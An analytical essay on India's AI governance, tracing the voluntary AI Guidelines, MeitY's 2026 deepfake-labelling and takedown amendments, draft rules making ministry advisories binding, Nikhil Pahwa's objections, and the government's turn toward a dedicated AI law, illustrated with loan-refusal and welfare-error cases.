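Before he joined the committee, Matthan had argued for waiting. In *A New AI Law*, published in Mint in December 2024, he recalled a lecture by the American judge Frank Easterbrook on "the law of the horse". Nobody needs a special law for horses, because the ordinary law on sales and injuries already covers a horse that is sick when sold or that kicks a passer-by. Matthan thought the same was true of much of AI, because legislators have usually written laws broadly enough to cover a harm whatever technology causes it.

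The abandoned permission requirement of March 2024 supports his argument, since an Act with the same flaw would have been harder to undo. Matthan (2025) welcomed the Guidelines in *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation* but pointed out that they were only a committee's recommendations. The government still had to decide which to carry out.

One supporter told DW that a light touch would help local firms compete globally. Krupesh Bhat, who runs the software company Melento, also liked the Indian approach, but he warned in Entrepreneur India that firms hoping to sell in regulated markets such as the European Union would have to document their data, testing and checks for bias anyway. Indian rules requiring the same records would therefore add little cost for those exporters, but more for firms that sell only in India.

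Critics doubted that voluntary commitments would protect people. Amber Sinha (2025), in *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, called the Guidelines India's first major regulatory document on AI, but added "if one can call it that" because they relied so heavily on industry to regulate itself. Shefali Malhotra, in *What It Will Take for India's New AI Governance Guidelines to Work*, argued that putting innovation ahead of restraint could weaken the safeguards. She would judge the framework by whether it delivered "tangible protections" to citizens. Urvashi Aneja, who founded the research firm where Malhotra works, told DW that the document did not explain how India would reach its goals.

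Matthan considers whether the law prohibits a harm, and often it does. His critics are partly addressing a different question, which is whether the person harmed can find out what happened and get it put right. A voluntary system is weakest here because the company that holds the evidence also decides how much of it to disclose.

The Wire pointed out that the Guidelines create no enforceable duties for the state's own high-risk uses of AI, such as in welfare and policing. This objection is harder for supporters to answer. If a welfare office's software wrongly cuts someone off, that person cannot switch to another office the way a customer who distrusts a chatbot can switch to another company's. The argument that regulation would burden a young industry also does not apply, since the government would be regulating itself.

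### A refused loan

Suppose a woman who runs a tailoring shop applies for a bank loan. The bank's AI system scores her application and rejects it. She suspects the system marks down women.

The Guidelines support her case in principle. The committee wanted AI systems to be fair, companies to explain them as far as is technically feasible, and people to have somewhere to complain. But she cannot take the bank to court for ignoring a sutra. She can use the bank's complaints process for its AI if there is one, but if the bank rejects her complaint, she has no further recourse under the Guidelines. Entrepreneur India identified grievance redress as a possible weak point.

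Existing law gives her more. The Reserve Bank's fair practices code forbids lenders to discriminate by sex, caste or religion, and the Reserve Bank has long told banks to give rejected applicants the main reasons in writing. The Internet Governance Project was right that she could challenge discrimination without an AI law, but she would struggle to prove it. The bank might truthfully cite a low credit score, but that would hide the problem if the score depends on something that disadvantages women, such as a short record of borrowing in one's own name. To show a pattern, she would need the results for thousands of other applicants, which only the bank has.

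The data protection Act will help a little by letting her ask for a summary of the personal data the bank is using and correct any mistakes. The government is phasing the Act in until May 2027, according to Nishith Desai Associates' *Technology Law & Policy 2026*, and even then she will have no right to an explanation of how the model reached its decision.

A binding duty could fill that gap. The bank would have to tell her that an AI system had scored her, name the factors that counted most against her and have an employee reconsider the case. It would also have to compare its approval rates for men and women with similar finances and report the results to the Reserve Bank. She might still be refused the loan, but someone with the power to punish the bank could check whether she was right.

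IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that the Reserve Bank's own committee has already recommended that lenders extend their audits to AI and tell customers when they are dealing with it. The Reserve Bank could make such measures compulsory for the lenders it supervises without a general AI law. They would cost banks something, but banking is an established industry that is used to inspection. For lending, at least, the case for waiting is weak. Police forces and welfare offices have no equivalent regulator, so Parliament would probably have to act there.

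### Where Pahwa stands

No response by Pahwa to either document has turned up, nor any statement on whether India should have a general AI law. IANS's *AI summit marks transformational moment in India's tech journey* reported the closest statements in time, a series of posts he made on 18 February 2026 during the government's AI summit. He thanked Narendra Modi for hosting it and predicted that it would make AI "a priority focus for ministries and state governments". He also called for open-source technology and small Indian language models suited to local needs. That call is closer to a view on the IndiaAI Mission's models than his post about Koo is.

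Pahwa thus shares the committee's enthusiasm for getting AI into use. We can't infer from this how he would regulate it, since someone can want AI in every hospital and also want a law on how hospitals use it.

Pahwa was close to Matthan on one point in March 2024, when he warned that making developers liable for an answer given to a single user would hold back AI in India. By that July he expected regulation eventually but did not know who should be liable, and the committee had not settled the question 16 months later. In 2026 he said platforms should remove intimate images at once, so he accepts a firm duty where the harm is plain. These remarks suggest that he prefers narrow rules to a general AI law, but he was speaking about particular disputes and may not have meant to propose a general policy. He talked mostly about developers' liability in 2024 and about the ministry's power in 2026,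 but the two positions are compatible and do not show a clear change of mind.

Pahwa has a more direct interest in copyright because he publishes news. The text and data mining exception that the committee favoured could let AI companies train on MediaNama's articles without asking him. In an earlier post, he wrote that Perplexity, an AI service that compiles answers from news and other sources, had him "worried for a while now", though that post was about how Perplexity compiles the news, not about training.

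His 2026 complaint about MeitY bypassing Parliament does not apply to the Guidelines, because they impose no requirements.

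## 2026: new binding rules and the plan for an AI law

The Guidelines kept India's general framework for AI voluntary, but about three months later MeitY issued compulsory rules on deepfakes. It amended the IT Rules on 10 February 2026, without a vote in Parliament, and gave companies ten days to comply. Pattanaik (2026), in *From Guidelines to Law*, calls these India's first binding rules specific to AI.

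### Labels and a three-hour deadline

The amendment covers "synthetically generated information", which Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Legislative Update IT Rules Amendment* (2026) describes as audio, visual or audio-visual content. A chatbot's written answer falls outside that definition, so the labelling duty would not have applied to Gemini's answer about Modi.

When a user uploads a video to a large social network, the network must ask whether the video is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label the video if it is synthetic. The earlier wording required large platforms to "endeavour to deploy" such tools, but MeitY has removed the word "endeavour", according to Mondaq's *MeitY Notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026*. A platform that knowingly permits unlawful synthetic content fails in its due diligence and may lose safe harbour. In April, IAPP reported a further proposal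 to keep the label visible throughout a video.

A person making a fake to deceive voters will also lie in the declaration, so in the worst cases the rules depend on how well the platform can detect fakes. Losing safe harbour is also a weaker threat to companies that make AI image generators, since the Guidelines committee doubted that many such systems had it in the first place.

MeitY used the same amendment to cut the time platforms have to remove unlawful content of any kind from 36 hours to three (Human Rights Watch, *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship*, 2026). Pahwa objected mostly to this change. In a webinar published by Frontline (2026), he cited a court filing in which X reported 29,000 takedown orders in six months, and asked who had the legal capacity to examine each one. That is about 160 orders a day, or roughly 20 every three hours. The total doesn't show how many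 orders concerned obvious crimes and how many concerned political speech, but a small legal team could not review either kind carefully at that rate. Pahwa gave thinner evidence that censorship had recently surged, telling The Wire that he had seen about six withheld posts in his X feed that day.

Pahwa said ten days was too short for "a major product shift", but he did not criticise the labels themselves in either interview. He also said that he and his colleagues had checked and found that no platform had complied. If he is right, every large platform was breaking the rules by April and MeitY could choose which one to pursue, much as it could have done with "unreliable" models in 2024.

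### Would platforms have to obey advisories?

On 30 March, MeitY published a second set of amendments in draft and described them as "clarificatory and procedural in nature". The draft would add a new Rule 3(4), under which platforms "shall comply with and give effect to" any advisory, clarification, guideline or similar document that the ministry issues by written order. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) quotes the draft as saying that compliance "shall form part of the due diligence obligations" under section 79. Because safe harbour depends on due diligence, the draft would make it depend on obeying ministry advisories.

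Pahwa told Frontline that there is "nothing clarificatory" about the rules, because advisories "previously never had legal power". The law firm JSA (2026) likewise told its clients that what had been reputational pressure would become an express obligation. Pahwa is right, because a rule that attaches a legal penalty to ignoring an advisory does more than clarify it.

The draft has some safeguards, which Pahwa did not mention in either interview. Each direction would have to name its legal basis and be consistent with the IT Act and the IT Rules. The permission requirement of March 2024 would probably have failed that test. JSA points out that a company could challenge an overreaching direction under Article 226 of the Constitution, which lets High Courts review government action. But if the company ignored the direction without suing first, and a court later sided with MeitY, it might have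 had no safe harbour in the meantime. Most companies would obey rather than sue or take that risk.

SFLC.in's *Comments on the Draft IT Second Amendment Rules, 2026* argues that the draft exceeds the IT Act, because section 87(3) requires the government to lay rules before Parliament and Rule 3(4) would let MeitY create duties without doing so. It warns that a future advisory on AI models could become binding under Rule 3(4). On this reading, the 2024 letters would not become binding retroactively, but MeitY could reissue them.

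MeitY can already do a lot without the new rule, as it showed that summer. After WhatsApp announced optional usernames on 29 June, the ministry gave it three days to explain why the feature should not lead to action under section 79. It also asked WhatsApp to delay the Indian launch until a consultation was over, IAPP reported. MeitY's fear that criminals would misuse usernames was reasonable, but its request came close to the prior permission requirement it had abandoned for AI models.

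The rest of the draft concerns news. Part of the system that applies to news publishers would extend to ordinary users who post about current affairs. A committee chaired by the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting could take up posts that a ministry refers to it, without waiting for a complaint. Pahwa called this a revival of the fact-check unit that the Bombay High Court had struck down. The comparison is loose because the draft does not create an official judge of what is false, but officials would again be able to start proceedings against posts about their own government. Pahwa also said the change would transfer power from MeitY to the broadcasting ministry, though this matters less than it sounds because Ashwini Vaishnaw heads both.

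### A confidential consultation

MeitY first allowed 15 days for comments on the draft. Pahwa says the ministry's secretary, S. Krishnan, told a meeting in April that it would extend the deadline. Human Rights Watch gives the new date as 29 April. The extension brought the comment period to 30 days, which Pahwa says is the minimum under the government's own policy.

But that policy also calls for publishing the comments. MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026) promised not to disclose them "to any one at any stage", so that people could write freely. Confidentiality might help a platform that fears the ministry, but then the public cannot tell whether the ministry ignored a good objection. Pahwa sent in 70 questions, published them and asked MeitY not to keep his comments secret. He recalled that the ministry published 600 pages of comments in 2019. When it refuses to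 publish comments now, MediaNama sometimes collects copies from the people who wrote them.

Pahwa called the consultation "a farce". His main evidence was journalist Aditi Agrawal's report that Krishnan had defended the February rules' ten-day deadline by telling platforms they should have started preparing when the draft came out. Pahwa took this to mean that the outcome was already settled. Krishnan may only have meant that the broad plan was unlikely to change. Even so, a company has little reason to argue against a draft that officials already expect it to be implementing.

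Pahwa wanted MeitY to withdraw the amendments and dismantle the wider system of takedown orders. The Editors Guild and DIGIPUB, which represents digital news publishers, also demanded withdrawal. There is no evidence that MeitY has withdrawn the draft or brought it into force.

### The summit and the new committees

On 18 February, two days before the deepfake rules took effect, Pahwa was much more optimistic. He called the government's AI Impact Summit in Delhi "a transformational moment" and saw the attendance of 250,000 people, many of them students, as the start of a change in mindset, IANS reported. He wrote that the summit might have organisational failings. He acknowledged that India lagged behind the United States and China, and that Indians used foreign models far more than domestic ones, but he thought India could still lead in applying AI to fields such as education, healthcare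 and manufacturing.

His prediction that ministries would make AI a priority seems to have been right. IAPP reported, citing Krishnan, that they submitted about 762 suggestions for using AI after the summit. But a suggestion may not lead to a working system, and the ministries might have made many of these without the summit.

In April MeitY set up a body to sort through such ideas. The AI Governance and Economic Group is to classify uses of AI as "deploy", "pilot" or "defer", study the effects on jobs, coordinate policy between ministries and plan the next decade of deployment. Vaishnaw chairs it, with his junior minister Jitin Prasada as vice-chair. According to IAPP, the members include:

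- the government's principal scientific adviser and chief economic adviser
- the chief executive of NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank
- the secretaries for telecommunications, economic affairs, and science and technology
- a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat

A second body, the Technology and Policy Expert Committee, advises on technology and strategy. Krishnan chairs it as MeitY secretary. Its members include three industry associations and academics such as Balaraman Ravindran, who led the work on the Guidelines.

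MeitY created both bodies by executive decision rather than by statute, and the government could reorganise or abolish them the same way. They can coordinate and advise but not enforce. If the group marked a use of AI as "defer", a ministry would probably listen, but a private company would not be breaking any law by going ahead.

The Guidelines called for the group to coordinate ministries and regulators, but MeitY gave no seats to the Reserve Bank, the telecom regulator, the competition authority or the Data Protection Board. The Reserve Bank has still acted on AI. In June it gave banks until the end of the month to report gaps in their defences against cyber risks from advanced AI. It then published draft guidance on managing the risks of the models banks use, including AI bought from outside suppliers. In banking, at least, a regulator with existing legal powers moved faster than the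 new bodies.

### The turn towards a law

In November 2025 the government held that India did not need a separate AI law for the time being. But on 11 June 2026 Vaishnaw told the Press Trust of India that the country needed a fresh law because the world of AI was "very different" from the one in which Parliament passed the IT Act in 2000.

Krishnan was more cautious on 3 July. He said existing law, with new rules made under it, had been adequate for the first problems, such as deepfakes, but that new threats were emerging. "We may need to make a new law," he said at a cybersecurity event (Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*). He gave no timetable. He later said the ministry would hold discussions and start drafting, but left open what form the law would take and how it would fit with existing Acts.

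On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. He said it would focus on safety and also cover deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological harm and skills. He was particularly worried that deepfakes were improving so fast that people could no longer tell them from real recordings. The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026) also quoted him as saying that AI "cannot be regulated by law alone" and needed a "techno-legal solution", and that industry had to take "the primary responsibility". On 23 October, at the NDTV World Summit, he said that AI's risks now warranted a law and that consultation would begin in the coming weeks, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

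The consultation paper was due by 8 November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that it was delayed, amid worldwide concern about AI and encryption. No later news of it has turned up.

The ministry's reason is partly fair, since a paper that ignored the latest models would be out of date on publication. But advanced models will keep developing, so MeitY could give the same reason next year. Even after publishing a consultation paper, the ministry would still have to consider the responses, draft a bill and get it through both Houses. In the meantime it can keep amending the IT Rules, as it did in February without waiting for the technology to stabilise.

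### What kind of Act?

Pahwa does not appear to have commented on the planned law or compared the forms it might take. His complaints about the IT Rules are still a useful guide to what could go wrong, because MeitY makes those rules under an Act of Parliament, and a new AI Act could leave just as much to the ministry. MeitY has used the short due diligence clause in section 79 to impose labelling and the three-hour deadline, and now proposes to use it for advisories too.

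Pattanaik describes a case that would test any AI law. A widow in Hyderabad lost her subsidised rice because a state computer system had wrongly matched her late husband, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner of a similar name. Officials trusted the system, and she had to prove that she was poor.

A detailed Act could require the welfare office to tell her that software had flagged her and why, and to have an official check the flag before stopping her rice. It could give her a right of appeal with a deadline for the decision. It could also create a regulator with fixed terms and its own budget, so that a minister could not dismiss its members for ruling against a government department. She could rely on these protections from the day the Act took effect, and the government would need another vote in Parliament to remove them.

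An enabling Act might only require anyone using high-risk AI to follow whatever rules the government prescribes. The widow would then have no new rights until a ministry wrote those rules, and the ministry might never classify welfare software as high-risk. The data protection Act of 2023 shows the risk of this approach. Parliament left much of the detail to rules, and the Act will not take full effect until May 2027. It also lets the government exempt state agencies by notification.

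An enabling Act could be worse for companies than no Act. A broad power to prescribe safety requirements could give MeitY the legal basis that its permission letter of March 2024 lacked, and companies that now have a good case against such a letter might no longer have one.

The Pioneer's *Sovereign Confusion* argues that a statutory framework sets boundaries "that cannot be easily overridden", but this is true only of the boundaries Parliament writes into it. Pattanaik is closer to right in arguing that what the law contains matters more than whether it passes, and that the law should hold the state to the same standard as business.

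There is a good argument for leaving some things to rules, because amending an Act is slow and a technical standard for watermarks fixed by Parliament in 2024 might already be obsolete. But a ministry can update a watermark standard without the power to decide who may appeal or which departments are exempt. Parliament could put the duties, appeals and regulator in the Act and leave technical standards to the ministry. It could also require its approval for any rule that creates a new duty, and let urgent rules take effect at once but lapse after six months unless Parliament votes to keep them. A statutory duty to consult for 30 days and publish the comments would address Pahwa's complaint about secrecy more reliably than the present policy does.

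Even a detailed Act will not help people who never learn that an official or a computer has made a decision about them. Pahwa says the Supreme Court's judgment in Shreya Singhal entitled identifiable users to a hearing when the government blocks their posts, but that officials have never followed it. He told The Wire that in 2014 even Kuwait replaced blocked content with a page that named the ministry responsible and explained how to challenge the order. The widow in Hyderabad would have needed a similar letter telling her that a computer had matched her husband to a car and where to dispute the match.
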